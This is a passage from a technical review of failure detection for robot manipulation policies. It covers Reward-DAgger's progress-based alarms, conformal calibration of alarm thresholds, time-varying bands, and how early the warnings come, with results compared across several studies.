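The detection tests used four long household tasks from LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark. For each task, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık recorded 200 rollouts of a policy that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They set aside 50 to train the monitors that needed training and evaluated on the other 150. The baselines were ThriftyDAgger, SAFE, logpZO and two methods that estimate uncertainty from the policy's own action generation, Diff-DAgger and UCF.

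Reward-DAgger had the highest peak balanced accuracy on every task, at least 0.96. At some settings that trigger early, logpZO was competitive.

The table shows the earliest mean trigger time at which each design reached a given balanced accuracy, converted to seconds out of the 40-second limit. A missed failure counts as 40 seconds. The last three rows come from an ablation. Its fixed-level alarm fires when progress drops below a set value.

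| Design | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gates, Task 0 | 7.4 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 15.6 |
| Both gates, Task 1 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 10.4 | 12.1 |
| Both gates, Task 4 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.2 | 15.1 |
| Both gates, Task 6 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 17.9 |
| Both gates, average | 8.0 | 9.4 | 11.1 | 15.2 |
| Drop gate only, average | 9.8 | 10.6 | missed on Task 4 | reached only on Task 1 |
| Stall gate only, average | 10.2 | 11.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
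| Fixed level, average | 10.8 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 16.9 |

The combined gates reached an accuracy of 0.80 within 18% to 22% of the time limit, and 0.95 within 30% to 45%. The stall gate alone could reach high accuracy on every task, and adding the drop gate usually made the alarm earlier. At an accuracy of 0.95, the combined gates had only a small advantage over a fixed level, which was slightly faster on Tasks 4 and 6.

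Each cell may use a different setting, so these are not the deployed setting's trigger times. On Tasks 4 and 6, which were not used to choose the deployed setting, it triggered after an average of 14.1 and 16.5 seconds, respectively.

These times are measured from the start of the rollout, not from failure onset, so they can show that one monitor fires sooner than another on the same failures, but not that either fires before the failure begins.

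The accuracy figures also need two qualifications. First, Robometer's training data include successful LIBERO-10 demonstrations, along with failures that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues made by adding noise to the demonstrators' actions. The reward model had therefore already been trained on these tasks. Second, the competing SAFE and logpZO monitors were trained on 50 rollouts per task.

Differences in rollout length may also contribute to the 0.96. With a 225-step window, a success that takes 260 steps gives the stall gate only 36 chances to raise an alarm, whereas a failure that runs for all 800 steps gives it 576. The comparison did not include a timer baseline, so it is unclear how much length contributes.

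### Carrying one setting to new tasks

Most monitors need a new threshold for each task. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık tested whether Reward-DAgger does too by choosing settings on a set of source tasks and applying them to other tasks. They chose the setting that raised alarms earliest among those whose balanced accuracy was within two percentage points of the best on every source task.

Choosing settings on one task was unreliable. On the other three tasks, balanced accuracy was 5.0 points lower on average than with settings chosen for those tasks. Choosing settings on three tasks and testing them on the fourth removed this average loss in accuracy. At equal accuracy, the detector fired 7.3% later on average with transferred settings, and 11.2% later in the worst case.

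The deployed setting was chosen on four source tasks together. It lost 1.3 points of balanced accuracy on Task 4 and gained 0.4 on Task 6. A setting chosen on only three of those source tasks lost 11.0 points on Task 4, so even three tasks do not guarantee good transfer.

Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık also replaced Robometer with RynnValue and repeated the tuning on two simulated tasks. Detection was similar, so the two-window rule does not seem to depend on using Robometer.

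### Results with human takeovers

Reward-DAgger is designed to collect useful corrections. In simulation, a stronger policy replaced the human and supplied 3,000 steps of corrections in each of three rounds. Success rates rose on all four tasks, and Reward-DAgger had the highest final success rate on two of them.

A person supplied the corrections over two rounds on a physical Franka arm, with the same setting as in simulation. The table shows how many of 20 rollouts succeeded without help.

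| Task | Starting policy | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | 13 | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 4 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 7 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Take a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket | 15 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Total of 80 | 39 | 51 | 42 | 44 |

Reward-DAgger has the better totals, but with 20 rollouts per task, differences of this size could be partly luck. The totals also measure how useful the corrections were, so they are only indirect evidence about detection.

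A second measure contains more direct evidence. Return on human effort divides the success rate with help available by one plus the share of rollouts in which the alarm calls for help:

ROHE = P(success with help) / (1 + H/T)

Here H is the number of rollouts with a call and T is the total. A rollout counted as a success if the policy finished alone or if an annotator judged that the state at the moment of the alarm was still recoverable. The human did not take over in these tests.

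Because T is only 20, one can calculate the number of alarms from the published values. For the final policy on the basket task, ROHE was 0.769, which equals 1/(1 + 6/20), so the alarm fired in six rollouts and all 20 rollouts succeeded with help. Only two rollouts failed without help, so four of the alarms came in rollouts that the policy completed alone.

The same calculation for all four final policies shows that the alarm caught 27 of 29 failures while the annotator still considered them recoverable. The two exceptions were in block stacking. This is encouraging for uses where a person can pick up a dropped object and carry on, although the flags may have come after the failure began.

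False alarms were more common than the average results suggest. Across the starting policy and two retrained ones, the alarm fired in 18 of 50 successful basket rollouts but only 1 of 24 successful bread rollouts. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık chose the basket task as the one unlike Robometer's training data, whereas the other three tasks had close counterparts there. Robometer's progress estimates may therefore have been less reliable on the basket task because it was unfamiliar. But the basket task is also the only one that involves moving two objects in sequence, which might cause predicted progress to pause or fall even on a familiar task. Block stacking, a familiar task, had at least four false alarms in 16 successful rollouts with the final policy.

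### Why single steps look so much worse

In RRM-Bench-1K, the same Robometer model detected only 26% of one-second falls in task state, and 18% of the falls it predicted were real. These low figures and the peak balanced accuracy of 0.96 can both be correct because the tests differ in several ways.

A rollout monitor needs only one correct flag per failure. If a failed rollout contains five setbacks and the model detects each one independently with probability 26%, it will detect at least one with probability 1 − 0.74⁵ ≈ 78%. But errors on successful rollouts accumulate in the same way. Robometer failed to register a rise on about 13% of the steps on which the task state improved. If every such step raised a flag, almost every 30-second success would trigger one. Reward-DAgger's long windows are therefore essential, because a brief error changes one or two estimates but rarely reverses the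 trend over several seconds.

The two tests also measure different abilities. Liang, Lin and colleagues score only steps on which the task state changed, so detecting a stall doesn't improve the score in their test. Reward-DAgger, by contrast, can easily detect a robot stuck beside the handle until time runs out. Robometer also detected over half of the lost achievements in the benchmark, so its weakness is mainly in detecting other setbacks, such as the end of a failed grasp attempt. Missing one of those does little harm if the long stall that follows is flagged.

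Familiarity may explain some of the remaining gap. The 0.96 comes from simulated tasks in Robometer's training data, while its balanced accuracy in unfamiliar real scenes was 0.74. The Franka experiment also used a cruder rule, so the difference between those numbers does not measure the effect of familiarity alone. Running the two-window rule on the Franka recordings would help separate the two causes.

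Checking for drops and stalls misses errors that don't interrupt the rise in predicted progress. If the arm puts the cup on the wrong shelf and the estimate still climbs smoothly to 1, neither window flags the failure.

### Other ways to recognise a stall

Comparing progress with a schedule can shorten the wait. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) trains a linear model to read task progress from a VLA policy's internal activations, using only successful rollouts. Its alarm score is how far estimated progress lags behind the normal schedule. If the cup task usually takes 30 seconds and progress stops at 0.5 after 15 seconds, the lag reaches 0.1 only 3 seconds later. However, a slow but successful rollout also raises the score. The probe, like SAFE, also depends on the policy's own features.

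A robot that oscillates, such as one repeatedly nudging a cup forwards and backwards, makes local progress every few seconds, so a rule that looks for an unbroken run of bad steps keeps resetting. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) therefore also checks whether the progress estimate has gone too long without exceeding its previous best. If the estimate moves between 0.5 and 0.6 for long enough, this check detects the stall even though half the steps are improvements. Recovery starts only if the robot is also in a state that permits it.

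### Predicting the lowest future safety margin

All these alarms wait for progress to suffer. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, instead train a value function to predict whether the policy's current course will lead to failure. They start with a momentary safety margin h, which combines three scores:

- whether the camera can see the target object
- whether the image resembles the demonstrations, measured by Mahalanobis distance in the policy's features
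- how well the gripper lines up with a good grasp

A small network learns how much each score matters at each phase, since the gripper inevitably hides the object during a grasp. The margin is positive when the combined score exceeds a learned threshold. The value function Q then predicts the lowest discounted margin still to come. Its training targets run backwards from the end of each rollout:

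y_t = min(h_t, γ · y_{t+1})

The final target is +1 after a success and −1 after a failure, and γ is 0.99. Suppose the last three margins are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Their targets are about 0.29, 0.30 and 0.30 if the rollout succeeds, but −0.97, −0.98 and −0.99 if it fails, even though nothing looked wrong at those moments. Training on these targets can therefore make Q turn negative before the failure becomes visible.

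While Q is positive, the policy acts normally. When Q drops below zero, a recovery controller adjusts the proposed action in the direction that raises Q, repeating the adjustment until Q is no longer negative, up to ten times. Q thus both triggers the correction and gives its direction, whereas a progress monitor can only stop the robot or call for help.

To get enough failures, Ahmed and Begum built a visual simulation of the workspace from 100 photographs and ran about 500 disturbed rollouts per task. They tested two tasks, picking up a piece of candy and placing it in a bowl. The policies succeeded 20% to 25% of the time alone and 100% of the time with TAIL-Safe, including in 50 trials per task on a physical arm. Two of the success rates without TAIL-Safe do not correspond to a whole number of successes in the stated number of trials, but the improvement is too large for this to matter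 much.

The warning's lead time is much less clear. The main text gives an average of 8.2 steps, or 410 milliseconds, but the appendix gives 23 milliseconds, less than half of one control step. Either would be too short for a person to react, so the method depends on automatic recovery.

On the candy task, disagreement among an ensemble of five policies detected unsafe steps at close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.525, because the policies tended to output the same wrong action.

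These results hold only near the training conditions. The tests moved objects by up to 5 cm and rotated them by up to 30 degrees, the same ranges as in the training rollouts, and Ahmed and Begum report that Q becomes unreliable beyond those ranges. The simulation also modeled contact too favorably, predicting success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. Each new task takes about three hours of preparation. Q predicts the outcome of one policy, so retraining that policy would make Q out of date. Reward-DAgger's gates kept the same setting throughout retraining, but they could respond only after progress had begun to worsen.

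## Setting the alarm threshold

Split conformal prediction is the usual way to choose an alarm threshold for an OOD score, and it limits how often the alarm interrupts rollouts that would have succeeded. It uses only successful rollouts, so nobody has to stage failures.

### A threshold from twenty successes

1. Freeze the policy, the reward model and the detector.
2. Run the policy on the calibration tasks and keep the n rollouts that succeed. Use none of them to train the detector.
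3. Record the highest OOD score in each rollout.
4. Choose α, the largest acceptable share of successful rollouts that raise an alarm.
5. Compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and set the threshold to the kth smallest of the recorded maxima. Flag a rollout when its score exceeds the threshold.

Suppose the cup task yields 20 successes, and the five highest maxima are 0.48, 0.52, 0.55, 0.61 and 0.74.

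| Limit α | (n + 1)(1 − α) | Maximum to use | Threshold | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.9 | 19th smallest | 0.61 | 2/21 ≈ 9.5% |
| 5% | 19.95 | 20th smallest, the largest | 0.74 | 1/21 ≈ 4.8% |
| 2% | 20.58 | 21st smallest, which does not exist | none | n/a |

If a new success comes from the same process as the other 20, its maximum is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks. It exceeds the 19th smallest calibration maximum only if it ranks 20th or 21st, which has probability 2/21. No finite threshold can guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 2% (α = 0.02) with 20 successful rollouts, because that requires at least (1 − α)/α = 49.

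At a limit of 5%, the threshold depends on a single rollout. The 0.74 might come from an attempt in which the cup slipped and the arm caught it. Removing that rollout would make the detector more sensitive, but the 5% limit would no longer apply to successes that include a slip and a recovery.

### What the limit guarantees

Agia shows that the probability that a monitor of this kind raises a false alarm at any point in a new successful rollout is at most α. The new rollout must come from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts and must not exceed the maximum length that the calibration covers. The rollouts must also be exchangeable, a slightly weaker condition than independent sampling, which means that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the data. In practice, the new and calibration rollouts must share the same policy, cameras and mix of tasks.

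The limit is marginal, which means that it holds on average over possible calibration sets. A particular set of 20 can be unlucky. With the 19th smallest maximum as the threshold, the true false alarm rate exceeds p with probability

(1 − p)²⁰ + 20p(1 − p)¹⁹

About 39% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true rate is above the 10% limit, and about 7% produce one whose true rate is above 20%. Collecting more successes makes large errors much less likely.

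The guarantee also averages over tasks. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* calibrates on 50 successes, five from each of ten tasks. A detector calibrated on a pooled set like this could meet a 10% false-alarm limit while flagging most successes on one task and none on the other nine.

The argument doesn't use failed rollouts, so the limit doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch failures or catch them early. A score made of random numbers satisfies the same limit, and so could a detector that raises a flag ten seconds after the cup hits the floor.

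The best threshold depends on the task and the consequences of a false alarm. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, raising α from 1% to 20% improved the weighted accuracy of random network distillation from 0.33 to 0.58 on a tool-hanging task. The same change lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.79 on a task where two arms passed a hammer between them and the camera was displaced.

### Why single frames are the wrong unit

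Neighbouring frames are so alike that 20 rollouts of 100 frames may behave more like 20 independent samples than 2,000. A threshold set at the 99th percentile of all 2,000 scores may therefore not give a 1% false alarm rate on new rollouts.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that each rollout has a constant score. The 99th percentile then falls within the highest-scoring rollout. A new success has a 1/21 chance of exceeding it, and if it does, it exceeds it on every frame, so the false alarm rate per frame is 4.8% rather than 1%. The alarm would interrupt about 5% of successes, compared with the 63% calculated earlier for the same percentile with independent frames. Using only each rollout's maximum score solves this problem however strongly the frames are correlated.

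Correlation between rollouts is harder to remove. Twenty successes from one afternoon share the same lighting, camera position and operator. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* warns that the guarantee does not strictly hold after deployment, because conditions change, hardware wears and sensors drift. The paper also averages thresholds over 32 random splits of its calibration rollouts, which makes the threshold less dependent on any one split, although the formal limit applies to a single split rather than to the average.

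### What an uncorrected quantile does

The "+1" in the rule for k is easy to leave out. Without it, the threshold is the plain 90% quantile, which for 20 maxima is the 18th smallest, or 0.55 in the cup example. The expected false alarm rate is then 3/21, or 14%, rather than at most 10%. With ten rollouts, it is 2/11, or 18%.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) state that they use the plain quantile in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, a detector that tracks objects in video and compares their paths and relative movements with those in expert demonstrations. They describe the resulting false-alarm level as indicative because the calibration sets contain only a few tens of demonstrations. With 25 demonstrations and a nominal limit of 5%, for example, the expected false-alarm rate would be 7.7% with the plain quantile and 3.8% with the corrected one. While the plain quantile allows more alarms, another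 choice can have the opposite effect. Only high scores raise an alarm, but the threshold is set using deviations both above and below the average score, so unusually low calibration scores can make the detector less sensitive.

They also report that a threshold set at a nominal level of 5% flagged 0.2% to 3% of normal steps, and one set at 99% flagged 10% to 15%. The nominal level limits the share of rollouts with at least one false alarm, not the share of steps flagged, so this mismatch alone is not evidence of poor calibration.

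The distinction matters for their main calibrated results, which average over nominal levels from 80% to 95%. Those levels nominally allow the alarm to interrupt most successful rollouts at least once. Their simpler score, which needs no training, worked best at levels of 5% to 15%. Their learned score became competitive only at 85% or more, a range hardly usable for a live alarm that stops the robot.

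### Constant thresholds and time-varying bands

The normal score may change during a task. Suppose the average score is 0.2 while a robot arm reaches for a cup and 0.5 during the grasp, when the gripper hides part of the cup. With a constant threshold of 0.61, a score of 0.45 during the reach would not trigger the alarm, even though it is far above normal for that phase.

A time-varying band follows the average. Builders divide the calibration successes into groups A and B. Group A provides the average score μ(t) at each step and a scale s(t), which determines where the band is wide or narrow. For each rollout in group B, they compute the largest value over time of

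(S(t) − μ(t)) / s(t)

where S(t) is the rollout's score. The width h is the kth smallest of these values, by the same rule as before, and the threshold is

η(t) = μ(t) + h · s(t)

If h · s(t) is 0.15 throughout, the threshold is 0.35 during the reach and 0.65 during the grasp, so the score of 0.45 during the reach now raises an alarm. The limit still applies to whole rollouts because each rollout in group B contributes one maximum.

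The details of the threshold calculation are easy to get wrong. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* prints the deviation as μ(t) − S(t), which would set the width from unusually low scores. An upper threshold needs S(t) − μ(t) instead. *Foresight* (2026), which monitors long manipulation tasks, gives formulas that compute the average and the width from the same rollouts. Each rollout then pulls the average towards itself. With 20 rollouts, each one's deviation at each step is 5% smaller than it would be from the average of the other 19, so the band is slightly too narrow for new rollouts.

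Splitting the data also leaves few rollouts for each part when they come from a real robot. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, the towel-folding band used 7 successful rollouts for the average and 23 for the width, while one spill-cleaning band used 4 for the average and 10 for the width. With 10 rollouts for the width, no finite band can guarantee a false-alarm limit below 1/11, or 9.1%.

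The same paper compares the two kinds of threshold on STAC, a score for inconsistency between successive action plans. Switching from a constant threshold to a band made detection earlier in all eight simulated settings. On a task of placing a nut on a peg, mean detection time fell from step 352 to step 119, while successful rollouts lasted 151 steps on average. Weighted accuracy improved in five settings and worsened in three, so some of the speed probably came with more false alarms. STAC also suits the band unusually well because it adds up inconsistency over the rollout, so a constant threshold has to exceed the total a normal rollout reaches by its end.

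Rolland and colleagues found a similar effect for a score that compares an object's whole path so far with the demonstrations. On a waste-sorting task, the best constant threshold, chosen with hindsight, had a Matthews correlation of 0.19 with the true labels (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a band reached 0.55. They hold the band constant after the last calibrated step, so a score that keeps drifting upwards will eventually cross it, and alarms in a long rollout may partly reflect how much time has passed.

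Bands also assume that each time step always falls in the same phase of the task. If new lighting makes the policy hesitate and the grasp comes 20 steps late, the normal rise in the score may cross the lower threshold set for a later phase. A constant threshold avoids this problem. Indexing the band by predicted progress instead of time could also help, but an error in the reward model would then shift the threshold too.

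### Smoothing and requiring two signals

A moving average prevents one noisy score from raising an alarm. Suppose the detector averages the last five scores and its threshold is 0.6. If the score jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 for one reading, the average reaches only 0.32. If it stays at 0.8, the average passes 0.6 on the fourth high reading, three readings later than without smoothing.

That delay depends on how often the detector computes a score. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses a five-score window in its simulated tests and computes one score every ten control steps. Three extra scores therefore take 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds at 20 steps per second.

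Calibrating the threshold on smoothed scores can shorten the delay, because smoothing usually lowers the maxima of successful rollouts and therefore the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.4 would raise an alarm at the second high reading. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* smooths over 50 samples but gives the most recent ones the most weight, which also shortens the delay.

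Requiring two signals to agree also reduces false alarms. Römer, Kobras and colleagues, for example, raise an alarm only when observations are unfamiliar and actions are uncertain. If each signal alone flags at most 10% of successes, the combined rule also flags at most 10%, and often far fewer. But the alarm can't be raised until both signals are above their thresholds. If unfamiliarity crosses its threshold at step 40 and action uncertainty at step 52, the alarm comes at step 52, or not at all if unfamiliarity has dropped back by then. Rolland and colleagues call such rules brittle.

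When an alarm requires both signals, calibrating them together can bring the false alarm rate closer to the 10% limit than calibrating each separately. One can put both signals on a common scale, take the smaller at each step, and apply the conformal rule to the maximum of that combined score. The individual thresholds can then be lower than if each signal had to meet the 10% limit alone. If either signal can trigger the alarm by itself, the false alarm rate can reach the sum of the two limits, so each signal would need a limit of 5% to guarantee at most 10% overall.

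### When the calibration no longer applies

A new scene can make a threshold useless even when the policy still succeeds. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* set threshold bands using successes in ordinary scenes, then tested them on a towel that started crumpled beside an unfamiliar spatula and on a spill task with a green towel instead of a white or grey one. Some detectors flagged every rollout. The paper suggests that slow or jerky successes in new scenes should perhaps count as failures. That definition may suit some users, but an operator who only wants the towel folded would still regard these flags as false alarms.

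The band can be recalibrated on successes collected in the new scene, but a policy that often fails needs many attempts to produce them. The spill-cleaning band needed 14 successes from a policy that succeeded in only 30% to 40% of attempts, which implies roughly 35 to 47 attempts. A new camera position is not always as harmful. In simulation, bands calibrated before the camera was raised by 10 cm generally still worked well afterwards.

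The increase in false alarms also depends on the score. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues set thresholds at the uncorrected 90% quantile, using 10 or 20 successful rollouts per task from unaltered scenes. Most of their test rollouts had altered cameras, lighting, objects or backgrounds. A score based on disagreement between two copies of the policy flagged 19% of successful rollouts, close to the 14% to 18% expected from the uncorrected quantile alone. The distance score logpZO flagged 42%, and random network distillation 46%. Harmless novelty probably caused most of the excess for these two scores.

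The threshold also needs to be recalibrated for each new policy checkpoint, even if the reward model has not changed. The retrained policy may move faster or approach the cup from another side, which changes the states the detector scores. If the detector uses the policy's internal features, even the same image may produce a different score. Reward-DAgger kept the same gate settings through retraining, but it offers no formal limit on false alarms.

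New tasks raise the same difficulty. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which learns failure scores for VLA policies, points out that unseen tasks are by definition unavailable for calibration. Its false alarm limit assumes that calibration and test rollouts are exchangeable, so its accuracy on new tasks is an experimental result that the limit does not guarantee.

### Calibrating on deliberate changes

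In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare for new conditions by creating some of them in advance. They start with the SAFE failure detector and add contrast sets: rollouts with a small, controlled change to the scene or instruction. In simulation, they place an irrelevant object on the table or paraphrase the instruction, then run the policy again. On real robots, the changes also include clutter and new objects. The policy may act differently after a change, so each rollout gets its own success or failure label.

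Adding these rollouts to the training data changes the failure score, while adding them to the calibration data changes only the time-varying band. Calibration for the simulated π0 policy, for example, used 45 ordinary successes and 53 from contrast sets. The tests then applied a broader range of changes, including new lighting and starting positions.

The table shows F1 scores at a nominal false alarm limit of 10%, averaged over 30 random seeds. The last row is for a detector that flags every rollout.

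| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Contrast sets in training | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Contrast sets in calibration | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Contrast sets in both | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Flag everything | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Adding contrast sets to training improved the F1 score in all four settings, while adding them only to calibration clearly helped in just one. On the real robot, using them in both places was worse than using them only in training, probably because successes in changed scenes have higher scores, which raises the threshold and makes the detector miss more failures. At this limit, no real-robot detector clearly beat flagging everything, although F1 gives that strategy a high score because failures were common.

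Rajaprakash and colleagues emphasise another measure, the area under the curve of true against false positive rates as α varies from 0.1 to 0.9. The full method raised it from 0.33 to 0.45 for simulated π0, from 0.59 to 0.80 for OpenVLA, from 0.26 to 0.38 for real π0 and from 0.55 to 0.67 for π0-FAST. The OpenVLA gain was the largest but was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The area covers only the part of the curve that these values of α reach, so a value below 0.5 does not mean worse than chance, and a method can increase its area partly by covering a wider range of false positive rates. Neither this area nor F1 shows whether the false alarm rate stayed near the nominal limit.

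Pooling further changes, such as new lighting and table textures, generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and paraphrases. Rajaprakash and colleagues also acknowledge that contrast sets do not restore exchangeability. A mixed calibration set limits the overall false-alarm rate for deployments with the same mix. If half the calibration successes come from changed scenes, a 10% overall limit allows a 20% false-alarm rate in changed scenes when ordinary scenes have none.

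### Testing the threshold on fresh successes

The most direct check is to freeze the threshold and count false alarms on successes that played no part in choosing it:

1. Record about 30 new successes under ordinary conditions, preferably on a different day from the calibration rollouts.
2. Repeat the same starting positions with one harmless change at a time, such as another lamp, a patterned tablecloth, an extra object beside the shelf or a slightly moved camera.
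3. Count the successful rollouts with at least one flag, separately for each condition and task.

A false-alarm rate estimated from a small sample is imprecise. Three false alarms in 30 successes give an estimate of 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. Zero false alarms in 29 successes would be reasonable evidence that the rate is below 10%.

If 3 of 30 ordinary successes raise an alarm but 14 of 30 do under the new lamp, the detector is reacting to harmless novelty. Adding lamp-lit successes to the calibration set would raise the threshold, but a threshold high enough to prevent these false alarms may also make the detector miss a dropped cup. Replaying recorded failures against the new threshold before using it would show whether the detector still catches them. If it doesn't, changing the features or the score is a better remedy than raising the threshold.

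## How long before failure the warnings came

A well-chosen threshold limits false alarms, but it doesn't determine whether an alarm leaves enough time to act. The most direct evidence for a reward model would be the time between a flag from its own OOD score and the onset of failure, but no published study seems to have measured this.

Huey and colleagues came closest to measuring how early the warnings came. They showed that reconstruction loss rose as a simulated humanoid fell, but only on a single trajectory. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested whether Robometer flagged failed rollouts, but not when, and they monitored its progress estimate rather than an OOD score. Reward-DAgger's trigger times also come from predicted progress and are measured from the start of the rollout. The RRM-Bench-1K videos would suit a direct test because annotators time-stamped each failed attempt and each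 lost achievement. One could compute an OOD score from Robometer's features on those videos and count how many setbacks it flagged in advance.

The other evidence comes from monitors of policies and world models, so it applies only indirectly to reward models. It may also overstate how early a reward model would give warning. A state that is unfamiliar to the policy may be familiar to a reward model with broader training data, so the reward model's OOD score might rise later or not at all.

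### Results by what is monitored

The table includes a method from *Coherent Moment Propagation* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2026) that estimates a policy's uncertainty without training a second policy. "Accuracy" means balanced accuracy unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Study | Monitored | Test data | Baselines | Result | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues | Reward model (progress) | 100 real rollouts | Four other monitors | Accuracy 0.74 | Not timed |
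| *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* | Policy | 12,000 simulated rollouts with flow-matching policies; 20 or 50 per real-robot setting | STAC, PCA-kmeans | Accuracy about 0.75 simulated and 0.74 real, using the best score in each setting | Usually before the average success ends |
| Römer, Kobras and colleagues | Policy | 1,500 simulated and 40 real rollouts | STAC, PCA-kmeans, logpZO, random network distillation on actions | Accuracy 0.78 | 0.30 of the time limit, caught failures only |
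| SAFE | Policy | Simulated π0 and OpenVLA rollouts in later tests by Rajaprakash and colleagues | Versions of SAFE with contrast sets | F1 of 0.81 and 0.88 | Measured from the start, with a miss counted as 1 |
| Römer, Seeliger and colleagues | Policy | Two simulated benchmarks and three real tasks | STAC, logpZO, random network distillation, action entropy | Accuracy 0.72 | About 0.38 of the limit, calculated below |
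| Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues | Policy | Nine tasks from LIBERO-90, a simulated benchmark | Five other uncertainty estimates | Accuracy 0.794 | 0.474 of the limit |
| Mahato and Ren | Policy | Failures among 100 simulated rollouts with a partly blocked view | Disagreement between actions | AUROC 0.972 for individual steps | Looks for the last 15 steps before failure |
| *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* | World model | 7 successes and 9 failures on a real robot | logpZO, reconstruction error and others | 92% classified correctly | One example of a rise before a drop |

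These results can't be ranked against each other because the tasks, failure rates and measures all differ, including how missed failures count toward detection times. SAFE also trains on recorded failures, while most of the other policy monitors need only successes.

*Foresight* also monitors a world model. Before the robot executes its next planned actions, a sequence model uses the world model's internal features to predict whether the rollout will eventually fail. Scoring a plan before it runs could give earlier warning than scoring its result. But the training labels record only whether each rollout succeeded, so measuring lead time would require annotating when each failure began.

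### How far into the rollout the flags came

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, the learned scores usually raised flags before the average successful rollout had finished. Many successful rollouts are still running at that point, so elapsed time alone would have been a poor way to identify failures. The STAC baseline, which uses a constant threshold, mostly raised flags later. When two arms had to pass a hammer between them, successes took 469 steps on average and STAC's first flag came at step 655, by which point a timer would have been at least as informative.

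Römer, Kobras and colleagues give enough detail to compare when the flags came with typical rollout lengths. The lengths below are in policy steps. At each step, the policy makes a new plan and carries out four or eight actions from it.

| Task | Test rollouts | Accuracy | Mean first flag | Average rollout | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push two blocks into matching boxes | 400 | 0.66 | 24 | 47 | 75 |
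| Place a block on a target area | 800 | 0.73 | 34 | 79 | 120 |
| Push a T-shaped block into position | 300 | 0.71 | 12 | 31 | 38 |
| Fold a rope into a pretzel | 20 | 0.85 | 23 | 55 | 70 |
| Push a chair under a table | 20 | 0.96 | 6 | 8 | 22 |

On the chair task, the average flag came about three quarters of the way through a typical rollout, since the average rollout lasted only eight steps. That is 27% of the time limit, but measuring against a limit much longer than a typical rollout makes any detector look faster.

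The choice of alarm rule mattered even more. Römer, Kobras and colleagues compared alarms that require both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions with alarms that require only one of the two. They also compared three kinds of threshold. The results below are averages over the five tasks and nominal false-alarm limits from 1% to 10%.

| Signals required | Threshold | Mean first flag, share of limit | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
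|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Time-varying, with a false-alarm guarantee | 0.47 | 72% | 16% |
| Both | Constant, with a guarantee | 0.45 | 59% | 13% |
| Both | Time-varying, without a guarantee | 0.30 | 91% | 35% |
| Either | Constant | 0.20 | 93% | 57% |
| Either | Time-varying, without a guarantee | 0.02 | 100% | 95% |

Their main result, a first flag at 0.30 of the limit, comes from the third row. The time-varying threshold with a guarantee had the same balanced accuracy, 0.78, but its flags came at 0.47 of the limit. The looser threshold in the third row caught more failures, and caught them sooner, but it also flagged about twice as many successes. Someone who needs the guarantee should expect the later time, and the guarantee doesn't cover the altered scenes where most test rollouts took place.

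Römer, Seeliger and colleagues measure how much two separately fine-tuned copies of a policy disagree. They report balanced accuracy and timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), from which one can estimate when the flags came. Rearranging the definition of TWA gives

(1/N_fail) Σ DTₙ = 2 × (balanced accuracy − TWA)

where N_fail is the number of failures and the sum of detection times DTₙ runs over the caught ones. With an accuracy of 0.72 and a TWA of 0.60, the right-hand side is 0.24. The detector passed 81% of successes without a flag, so it must have caught about 63% of failures, and the average flag on a caught failure came at about 0.24/0.63 ≈ 0.38 of the limit. This is approximate because the published figures are rounded averages over several environments.

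### Uncertainty from a single policy

To avoid needing a second policy, Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues ask how much the planned actions would change if the weights in the policy's last layer were slightly different but still consistent with the training data. They represent these plausible weights with a Gaussian distribution fitted after training.

The difficulty is that the policies they study build each plan in T small steps, starting from random noise. An earlier method, BayesDiff, treats the error in the weights as independent at each step. In one dimension, if that error changes the network's output by a typical amount σ, each step shifts the plan by σ/T. Independent shifts add up to a variance of

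T × (σ/T)² = σ²/T

which vanishes as the steps become finer. In reality the same weights act at every step, so the shifts point in the same direction and add up to σ, with variance σ². Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues keep track of how the plan and the weights vary together, which preserves this variance. On three simulated tasks their estimates were within 0.2% of the variance from thousands of sampled sets of weights, while BayesDiff recovered only 6% to 23% of it.

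They also had to give the last layer the policy's existing embeddings of the images and instruction. When the layer had only its ordinary inputs, the estimated uncertainty hardly changed as an instruction became vaguer, even though the policy succeeded less often. Adding the embeddings made the uncertainty rise in these cases.

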